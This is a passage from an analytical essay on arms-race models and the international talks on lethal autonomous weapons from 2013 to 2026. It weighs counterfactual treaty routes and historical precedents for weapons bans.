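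The rival has a matching equation. If both sides have the same k, a and g, they end up with the same level of arms, x. Growth stops when kx − ax + g = 0, so the stable level is x = g/(a − k).

With a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 2, the stable level is 2/0.4 = 5. Two rivals that each start at 1 add arms at a rate of 0.6 − 1 + 2 = 1.6. The rate falls to 0.4 when they reach 4, and to zero at 5. Rapid growth today therefore does not prove that the race will continue forever. If k exceeds a, however, there is no stable level, and both arsenals grow faster and faster. Richardson suggested that this could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy.

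The numbers in the table are invented and have no particular unit.

| Situation | a | k | g | Stable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| An agreement calms mutual fear | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| The constant push halves | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weapons become less of a burden | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Less of a burden, with calmer rivals | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Weak fear, strong constant push | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5 |
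| The same push with no fear at all | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agreement that calms fear lowers the level from 5 to 3.3. If cheap components reduce the burden of each weapon at the same time, the level returns to 5, and the agreement will look like a failure even though the level would have been 10 without it. In the last two rows, the rivals have the same arsenals as at the starting point, but they built them mostly for reasons other than fear, so removing their fear completely would lower the level by only a tenth. At the original values, it would lower the level from 5 to 2.

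A treaty could also cap numbers directly, which none of the three terms represents, but the pressure to build would remain. If the original rivals agreed to stop at 3, each would still want to grow at a rate of 1.8 − 3 + 2 = 0.8, and the treaty would have to prevent that growth for as long as it lasted.

The model is much better for clarifying an argument than for measuring an arms race. Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But as Smith explains, spending also grows exponentially if each country responds only to internal pressures, or if both respond to a third country. Dieter Senghaas, a critic of the whole approach, thought research on the origins of particular weapons pointed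 to self-centred national policies and made the action-reaction account dubious.

Smith reports limited statistical support for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on how researchers measure spending and which other variables they include. Nobody can run even this sort of test on autonomous weapons, because governments do not publish how many they have.

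### Which game the rivals are playing

Even if fear drives the build-up, the remedy depends on what each side would do if it stopped being afraid. Jervis used two games to distinguish the possibilities. In the stag hunt, which he took from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. A government in this position would most like neither side to have the weapons, and builds them only because it fears the other side will.

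In the prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to be the only one with the weapons. Its second choice is mutual restraint, followed by a race, and the worst outcome is to hold back while the other side builds. The stag hunt swaps the top two, so each government prefers mutual restraint to being the only one armed. Reassurance can then be enough for an agreement to work, since a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to build. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government with the same trust is still tempted to cheat. If the game is played only once, its rational choice is to build, but restraint can be rational if the rivals expect to deal with each other indefinitely and can respond to cheating.

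Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson that comes close to ranking the outcomes in this way. Nicholson was considering railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building, but he never considered the case in which neither country built. Which game the British were in depends on whether they preferred that case to having the only railway.

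The equivalent evidence for autonomous weapons would be planning papers in which officials compare being the only side to have them with neither side having them. It would also count against the stag hunt if a government kept buying the weapons after reliable intelligence showed that its rival had stopped. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a government in either game will say that it arms only because others do.

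A government may also prefer a race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win or needs drones against a third country. This ranking fits neither game, and no amount of trust or inspection would make a ban attractive to a government that holds it. Russia and Ukraine have both had obvious uses for these weapons, whatever the other side did with its own. The ranking may therefore be common during a war, even among governments that would have ranked the outcomes differently ten years earlier.

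### What rivals know about each other's progress

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that openness meant to reduce fear can also make rivals more reckless. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each starts with some research capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The better performer is more likely to win and use the technology, but if the winner has neglected safety, a disaster may harm both sides.

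The result depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and on what the states know about each other's capabilities. If each knows only its own, weak states cut corners on safety because they assume they are behind. If both capabilities are public and far apart, the laggard has little to gain by taking risks, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they are nearly level, both states take more risks, since a little less safety could decide the race.

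In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is the harm to a state if a rival wins without a disaster, on a scale where winning is worth 1 and disaster 0. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance. When races are less decisive, openness reassures states more than it makes them reckless. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until their index of decisiveness reached 6, and riskier above that.

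The three researchers illustrated this with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The researchers argued that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented a dangerous race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 encouraged racing instead, because it showed Washington that a close rival had just overtaken it. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

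The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not test the model. The harm they describe in the missile case was a larger arsenal, whereas their model is about accidents caused by skimping on safety. The model also fits autonomous weapons only loosely, because no state wins a drone race outright and then implements the technology alone. An extension in which the loser's conduct also affects the risk comes closer. In that version, both states spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

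Most improvements in drones probably resemble a new fighter aircraft. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race for such an aircraft to cause little corner-cutting, because losing it does relatively little harm. If so, sharing information about capabilities would more likely have made governments careful than reckless. Leaders who believe Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world would see much higher stakes. The rivals' relative positions matter too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if the hostility between the rivals is moderate or its own capability is low.

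### Whether the build-up is a reaction

Replicator is the clearest evidence that the United States was reacting to China. Defense One describes the programme, announced in 2023, as a strategic counter to China. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who announced it, said cheap autonomous systems would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. She wanted several thousand systems within 18 to 24 months.

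But Hicks was responding more to Chinese ships and missiles than to Chinese autonomous weapons. In Richardson's equation for the American build-up, the Chinese weapons (y) were of a different kind from the American ones (x). If Beijing had agreed in 2022 to build no autonomous weapons, its fleet and missiles would still have given Washington most of its stated reason for Replicator. An agreement that removed that reason would have had to cover a much wider military balance, which both sides would have found harder to accept.

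The timing of the funding is also hard to explain as a reaction to China. Replicator was struggling by 2025. According to Defense One, its drones had technical faults and cost too much, the Pentagon failed to obtain software that could command large mixed swarms, and the programme had no dedicated budget line. The Pentagon merged it into DAWG late that year, then requested a far larger budget for the new office. No public evidence shows a comparable jump in Chinese production. Replicator's failure and the example of Ukraine explain the timing better, though rivalry with China may well have made the request easier to defend.

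The evidence from Chinese doctrine is mixed. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, accused the United States of provoking competition among major powers, and warned that China risked falling a technological generation behind. In "Battlefield Singularity" (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, showed how closely Chinese strategists studied American plans for AI. This is consistent with fear of a rival. But in 2017 Xi Jinping set 2035 as the date for modernising the armed forces and the middle of the century for making them "world-class". That timetable, fixed decades ahead and six years before Replicator, looks more like Richardson's constant g than a response to any American programme.

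The order in which countries unveil drone swarms can be a misleading sign of who is reacting to whom. A Chinese state company showed off a swarm of 67 drones in November 2016. The Pentagon revealed in January 2017 that it had flown 103 small drones together, and in June the Chinese company announced a flight of 119. Both countries were evidently working on swarms already, so the June flight may not have been a reply to the American one. The Chinese engineers may simply have enjoyed beating the record.

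The reorganisation of armed forces around drones has a similar problem. Russia set up its separate branch for unmanned forces before the United States set up its new command, but Ukraine had already created such a branch in 2024, and both countries were studying the war there. This is the third-country problem that Smith described, in which two states appear to react to each other while both react to something else.

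The evidence supports a modest version of the reaction hypothesis. The United States and China arm partly because of each other, but each fears the other's military power as a whole. Nobody has shown that either would have bought far fewer autonomous weapons if the other had bought none.

### When arming is the sensible choice

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, rejected the assumption made so far that a lower level of arms is always the better outcome. He argued that a state should arm if a build-up is the best way to protect itself and its other vital interests in the situation it faces, even if this might provoke a war, because the alternatives would be worse. Races are dangerous when a state arms although its situation does not call for it, which makes the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely.

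A build-up can thus be rational without being safe. In later work, Glaser listed conditions that can justify one, including an advantage for attack, a rising adversary, and new technology that makes a leading power's existing weapons obsolete. American officials could plausibly cite all three. China has grown stronger, and cheap drones and missiles threaten the expensive ships and aircraft that American superiority has rested on. Whether a build-up is justified also depends heavily on what leaders know about their rival. In the missile race of the 1950s, American leaders who believed the Air Force's estimates had some reason to hurry. By 1961 they knew that they were well ahead, so the growth of the American force to more than a thousand missiles is much harder to justify as a reply to Soviet numbers.

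The other side's motives also matter. In *Fear Factor*, a Foreign Affairs article, Glaser (2024) distinguished greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, which for the United States would mean strengthening its military advantages over China and Russia. If the rival is insecure, the same policy may frighten it into building more, a problem known as the security dilemma. Governments do not always fit into one group. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, political and military leaders before 1914 saw build-ups as opportunities as well as threats, and used them as a tool of policy.

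Smaller arsenals alone would not have made an agreement on autonomous weapons worthwhile. If China wanted the weapons to help it take Taiwan, an agreement that only the United States kept would have made such an attack easier. If both governments mainly wanted to avoid falling behind, both could have gained from a limit, provided each could tell whether the other was keeping it.

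## The Geneva talks from 2013 to 2026 and the alternatives refused

Governments rarely publish whether they would prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, but since 2013 they have had to say in Geneva what they were prepared to sign. At most stages of the talks, some states wanted more than the meeting agreed to, and the record usually shows which states refused.

### How the subject came to Geneva

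Campaigners asked for rules before there was much to regulate. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to declare national moratoria. He also wanted the UN's human rights chief to convene a panel that would propose an international framework within a year (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

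No major military power declared a moratorium, and Britain argued that existing law was sufficient. In November 2013 the CCW's parties took up a milder suggestion from Brazil and France and agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which could discuss the subject but not negotiate.

The choice of forum had lasting effects. The CCW belongs to the laws of war, so human rights got less attention than Heyns had wanted, and its consensus rule gave every party a veto. But the choice was reasonable. The main military powers were all parties, and in 1995 the parties had banned blinding lasers before armies had put them into general use, which set a precedent for another early ban.

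The diplomats lacked urgency. Blanchard and Goussac point out that the early appeals relied on predictions, because the autonomous weapons of the day had caused little public concern. In July 2015 more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, joined by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, tried to create that urgency with an open letter. They expected autonomous weapons to become feasible within years rather than decades. They thought an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, and that the weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs because they needed no rare materials. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

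The researchers' forecast of cheap mass production has held up well. Their proposal was weaker because it relied on distinguishing offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is very hard with drones. They also had no specific answer for a government that expected to win the race.

The CCW's parties created the GGE at their fifth review conference, in December 2016, with a mandate to explore and agree on possible recommendations. By then 19 governments had joined the campaign's call for a ban, none of them a leading producer of such weapons. The UN cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several states had not paid their dues, and the experts did not meet until November.

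### Principles instead of rules

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument. *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018) reported that the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a treaty after a week of talks. That November the parties extended the discussions with no clear objective and less time than before, according to *Handful of Countries* (2018), a campaign press release from the Future of Life Institute.

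The experts agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. These affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Governments could accept the principles fairly easily, since they mostly restated existing obligations. But governments could not agree on whether the next step should be a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law.

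The next opportunity for a treaty mandate was the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, nine months after a UN panel reported that a drone might have carried out an autonomous attack in Libya. Sixty-eight states called for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) that Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for one. The parties told the experts to continue their work but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

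A weaker alternative to a treaty was also open in 2021. The US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia opposed this option, and so did campaigners, who wanted a treaty and had little interest in a substitute.

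### Pressure from New York

The treaty's supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a legal instrument by 2026. A few weeks later 164 states voted in committee for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against it. The United States voted in favour, but the resolution only requested that the secretary-general collect governments' views and report on them.

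Later that month the CCW's parties gave the GGE a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without prejudging its nature. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaigning coalition, argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had chosen such a long mandate in the hope of keeping the work away from New York. Nobody has proved that motive, but the timing is consistent with it. If the coalition was right, the threat of a rival forum led the parties to give the experts a better mandate, but it also delayed the supporters by three years.

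The experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. During the first week of the March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from more than 40 to more than 70 (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That same week, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus. It contains the first agreed characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later and called the result monumental, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

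At the meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. France listed subjects missing from the agreed text, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The draft of December 2025 had contained such a limit. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*.

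Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The United States praised the report, then asked for a multi-year mandate and more work on how existing law applies. India also wanted further deliberation. Austria objected that another mandate to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues.

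### The vote and the conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States had voted in favour in 2023, but overall support was almost unchanged even though the request was now much stronger.

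The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations to produce a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

Russia first objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which blocked the agenda on the first day and forced delegates to continue informally. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats who told the Guardian that the Russians had obstructed deliberately while the Americans had sought a consensus statement. The conference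 ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Procedural disputes also kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the rest of the convention.

The final argument was partly over the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports conference president Julien Thöni as saying afterwards that some delegations refused to accept it. The parties agreed instead that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. A News reported that the experts may also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

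This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to produce only the elements of an instrument. The word "elaborate" need not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties told an earlier group to "negotiate an instrument" on unexploded munitions, without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But the new mandate again requires consensus, so Russia or any other party can block the result in 2028.

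Several American allies were also reluctant. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* listed Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan among the sceptics of binding rules. Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine relayed a Guardian account that added France and Germany and said all six preferred a non-binding agreement. That is doubtful for France, whose delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Head Topics also described a French attempt during the conference to combine binding and non-binding parts.

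China's position is less clear. A month after China abstained in New York, Antena 3 listed it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. In September its delegate had asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, spoke of a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks very little by sounding open to a treaty while it can count on Russia and the United States to refuse one.

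### A negotiating mandate in 2016

The smallest change to this history would have been for the Fifth Review Conference to instruct the new group to negotiate a protocol. Nothing technical prevented this. The blinding-laser ban offered a model, which China's delegation cited approvingly in 2016. Governments had also invested less in autonomous weapons than they have now, so they had less to give up.

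Russia and the United States would still have had to agree to a mandate in 2016. In 2017 Russia argued that the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons was the main problem in the discussion and did not justify a preventive ban. In 2018 both countries were among the five that blocked a treaty. Either might have taken a different position in 2016, but no evidence suggests it. Both would therefore have had to change their policy, in addition to a change of wording in Geneva.

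Russia's argument also shows why acting early was less promising than it looks in hindsight. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and difficult to change by the time they understand it. In 2017 Russian diplomats said there was nothing yet to regulate, and by 2026 they were citing the weapons' great advantages. It is hard to find a year in between when neither reason for refusing would have applied.

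A mandate would not have guaranteed a protocol. After a decade of discussion, the experts needed three years of work on a text to agree on a characterization of autonomous weapons and some non-binding elements. If they had started that work in 2017 and gone equally fast, they might have had something similar by 2020, before the full-scale war in Ukraine gave many armies a use for these weapons. That would have been worth having, but a binding ban by then would have required the powers to accept what they refused in 2018, 2021 and 2026.

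### A treaty without the producers

Supporters of a treaty could also have negotiated one outside the CCW. When the CCW's parties failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, which they signed 14 months later. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. After the CCW talks on autonomous weapons failed in 2021, campaigners called for the same approach. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the failure as the best chance in years for a treaty, because a handful of states could not block one in another forum.

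States that wanted a legal instrument could, at least in principle, have negotiated one outside the CCW. There were 68 of them in 2021 and 130 by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But no government started a separate process, as Canada and Norway had done. Austria held a large conference in Vienna in 2024 but did not open negotiations. Many supporters did not want to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September 2026, but warned in the same speech against moving the subject outside the CCW because competing forums would deepen the divisions.

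The main objection to a ban, which diplomats raised in 2021, was that it would be of little use if dozens of countries that did not make the weapons signed it while those developing them stayed out, as A News reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). This objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. Mines mostly harm people in the countries where armies lay them, so a treaty among those countries can save many lives without the United States or Russia, and the landmine treaty did. But a race between the United States, China and Russia would not slow down because Austria and Mexico renounced autonomous weapons.

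In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that it was unlikely to succeed because it copied the earlier campaigns' methods without adapting them, and they recommended changing the forum, the arguments and the design of the rule. A landmine is an object that inspectors can recognise and campaigners can photograph beside its victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any drone. Armies could also give up mines without losing much, but many now think they cannot fight without drones.

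Rosert and Sauer's criticism explains much of the campaign's difficulty but probably less of the outcome. A better campaign might have won over more governments sooner. But the campaign eventually won 163 votes, far more than the CCW has members, and the governments that refused were also the ones that cared least about campaigners' opinion.

Supporters had two further routes that required a smaller break with existing institutions. One was to take a draft from the consensus forum to the General Assembly and adopt it there by vote. States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, described this treaty to Kommersant as a warning, calling it a hasty success on paper that changed little in practice. He has a point about its effects, but China abstained in 2013 and joined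 the treaty in 2020, which shows that a state that doesn't support a treaty at first may still join it later.

The other route was Article 8 of the CCW, under which the secretary-general must convene a conference to negotiate a protocol if a majority of the parties, at least 65 of the 128, support a written proposal for one. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, so the majority may have existed. Some of the 66 would surely have hesitated to force a conference against the wishes of the great powers. The conference might still have needed consensus to adopt a protocol, because under Article 8 protocols are adopted in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus.

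States could have agreed a treaty outside the Geneva talks without the rivals' acceptance, but it would have done little to limit the rivals' own build-up. It could plausibly have limited the spread of the weapons among the states that joined, and restricted what those states sold or allowed others to buy.

### An early two-tier approach

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all others. Under these rules a navy could keep its missile-defence guns and an anti-radar drone would be legal over a defined patch of sea, but a drone that searched a town for armed men would be illegal.

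This design removes one real objection to a general ban. Kozyulin told Kommersant that Moscow fears that restrictions aimed at "killer robots" would catch highly automated systems already in service, a worry that any state with modern air defences could share. The design also had a precedent in the CCW's own protocol on mines, which prohibits some types and regulates others. Diplomats could have proposed something similar in 2017 or 2018. In those years the campaign asked for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the most prominent compromise, from France and Germany, was a political declaration that campaigners considered too weak.

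The report of September 2026 is good evidence that the rivals could accept a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The French delegate said that the report confirmed this structure, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the consensus. They did so on the condition that the text was not binding and that its prohibitions stayed close to what the laws of war already forbid, such as weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that the experts were not even discussing a ban on weapons that target people.

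A weak two-tier agreement was therefore possible early on, but a strong one was improbable. The best moment for the weak version was probably the ten weeks or so between the American offer of December 2021 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, or shortly before then if Washington had changed its position sooner. A political text in 2021 would have given armies an agreed characterization and a list of precautions five years earlier, while they were still writing their own rules for testing and use. That might have made some weapons more predictable, but it is difficult to see how it would have reduced the number bought.

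Of the three alternatives, the rivals were most likely to accept this one, mostly because it would have demanded the least of them. Campaigners had a serious reason to resist it, since a government that has signed a political declaration can present the problem as solved, and the pressure for a treaty may then fade. We can only guess whether a weak agreement in 2021 would have led to a stronger one or taken its place.

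### Whether the consensus rule was to blame

After the 2021 conference, the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule. The figures seem to support this complaint. In 2026, five states voted against a resolution that 163 supported, and a month later the negotiating mandate it called for failed because the CCW gives each party a veto. The rule also weakened the texts, since delegations that wanted any report in September had to accept deletions in the last week.

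However, one piece of evidence cited against the consensus rule, that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years, is wrong, because its parties adopted Protocol V, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, in 2003. The claim comes from the Guardian's account, as relayed by Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine. The parties have not banned or restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s. But they banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule, so consensus does not make a ban impossible if the powers are willing to do without the weapon.

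The veto has sometimes worked against the major powers too. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China, the largest owners of cluster munitions, supported a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only older ones. About 50 states blocked it because it was much weaker than the treaty that many of them had already signed outside the CCW.

Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so even if the November 2026 conference had decided by majority, Russia and the United States could have stayed out of the negotiations or declined to ratify the result. Both had voted against even asking for such negotiations. Without Russia, the conference would still have faced an American proposal for a non-binding text and several allies that preferred one. By the stricter standards for judging counterfactuals, a treaty that the rivals would have accepted was never "narrowly rejected", however lopsided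 the votes were.

The consensus rule probably mattered more for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. As long as Russia is certain to block a treaty, they never have to decide whether to sign it. Britain had resisted a broad ban on cluster munitions for years. In May 2008, with more than a hundred governments about to adopt one in Dublin, it gave up its remaining stocks and joined them. A majority vote on autonomous weapons could have forced a similar decision on several states that build or export drones, and some of them might unexpectedly have signed.

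## Whether a ban would have held: earlier bans and the war in Ukraine

A government that signed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 would have had to decide whether to keep it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Governments faced similar decisions in the Second World War, when the great powers hardly used poison gas against each other but began abandoning their rules on submarine warfare within weeks. A ban is more likely to last if soldiers lose little by obeying it, so whether this one would have held depends largely on how useful autonomy turned out to be in Ukraine.

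### The conditions for a lasting ban

Two American law professors, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, separately studied past attempts to ban weapons to find out why some bans lasted. Building on both studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) thought a ban's prospects depend on how much states want it and whether they can make it work. How much states want a ban depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. To make the ban work, states need a clear line between what is and isn't allowed, the practical ability to obey, and a way to check that others are obeying. They also need the cooperation of every country that matters, which is easier to get when only a few countries have the weapon.

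All four researchers gave great weight to military value, but it doesn't explain the history of gas. Gas is useful, if only because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War, but did not use it in any significant way against each other on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments had learned from the previous war that gas would add to the horror without deciding anything, and that each side feared retaliation. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with. The rule against gas was also simple. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" avoided the questions an agreement on "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom.

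Crootof also considered substitutes, since an army will give up a weapon more readily if something else does the same job. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged her conditions with Watts's into a list of twelve. She found that only one, the involvement of campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that a ban would fail. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to accept a specific rule soon, largely because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

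The obvious weakness of these lists is that their creators already knew how each case had turned out when they chose the conditions, and they had only a few dozen cases, many of them related. The best evidence for such a list would be a correct prediction, and Scharre and Lamberth came close to making one. They noted in 2022 that Ukraine and Finland had hinted in 2014 at leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines, and that countries near Russia might come to regret giving up weapons they had not expected to need. In 2025 several of those countries gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

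The table applies five of the conditions to the main precedents and to a possible ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ratings are rough.

| Rule | Military value | Clear line | Substitutes | Stigma | Few holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate | Yes | Some | Strong | No |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | High for some armies | Yes, with exceptions | Some | Strong | No |
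| Bombing from balloons (1899) | Low, then high | Yes | Artillery | Moderate | Yes |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | High | No | Few for a weaker navy | Strong | No |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people, as of 2018 | Unknown | Doubtful | Piloted drones | Growing | Yes, but not for long |

### Blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon in battle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recommended the ban to CCW diplomats in 2015 as a model for autonomous weapons, and the ICRC still cites it as proof that acting early works.

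Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. To make the danger more vivid, the Red Cross compared the potential victims to the soldiers blinded by gas in 1918. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two blinding weapons for sale, which made the subject harder to dismiss. The Pentagon cancelled its own research shortly before the next CCW meeting, and that year the parties agreed not to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Crootof reported twenty years later that no party had broken the rule and that no state at all had used such a weapon in war.

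She objected to the comparison with autonomous weapons because armies had given up so little. They may still use lasers to aim and measure distance, even if a laser accidentally blinds someone. They may also dazzle people temporarily, which often achieves the same military purpose. Governments in 1995 also knew exactly what they were renouncing, whereas in 2018 nobody could say how useful an autonomous weapon would be five years later.

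Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons are a much broader class with the potential to revolutionise warfare, but argued that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but armies will be very reluctant to give up a weapon with that potential, which is a reason to doubt that a ban would last.

The laser ban's effect on non-parties is hard to judge, because they have not used the weapon but may never have wanted it. The Pentagon cancelled its programme before any treaty obliged it to. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the campaign influenced at least one government that had been interested in the weapon.

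### Balloons and submarines

In 1899 the states that met at The Hague banned the dropping of projectiles from balloons for five years. They set a time limit because they expected more accurate balloons. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899 but now supported extending it, because aircraft threatened a country that relied on its navy for protection. The conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany and Italy did not sign. An Italian pilot bombed Turkish forces in Libya in 1911. In August 1914 a German airship attacked Liège and killed nine civilians.

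Germany had not accepted the 1907 renewal of the Hague prohibitions, so its attack on Liège was not quite the disregard of them that Scharre and Lamberth describe. More accurately, the ban ended for the states that mattered once they had a use for the weapon. Britain's change of mind also shows that a promising new weapon can attract supporters to a ban as well as opponents, because a state that expects to lose a race has good reason to want it called off.

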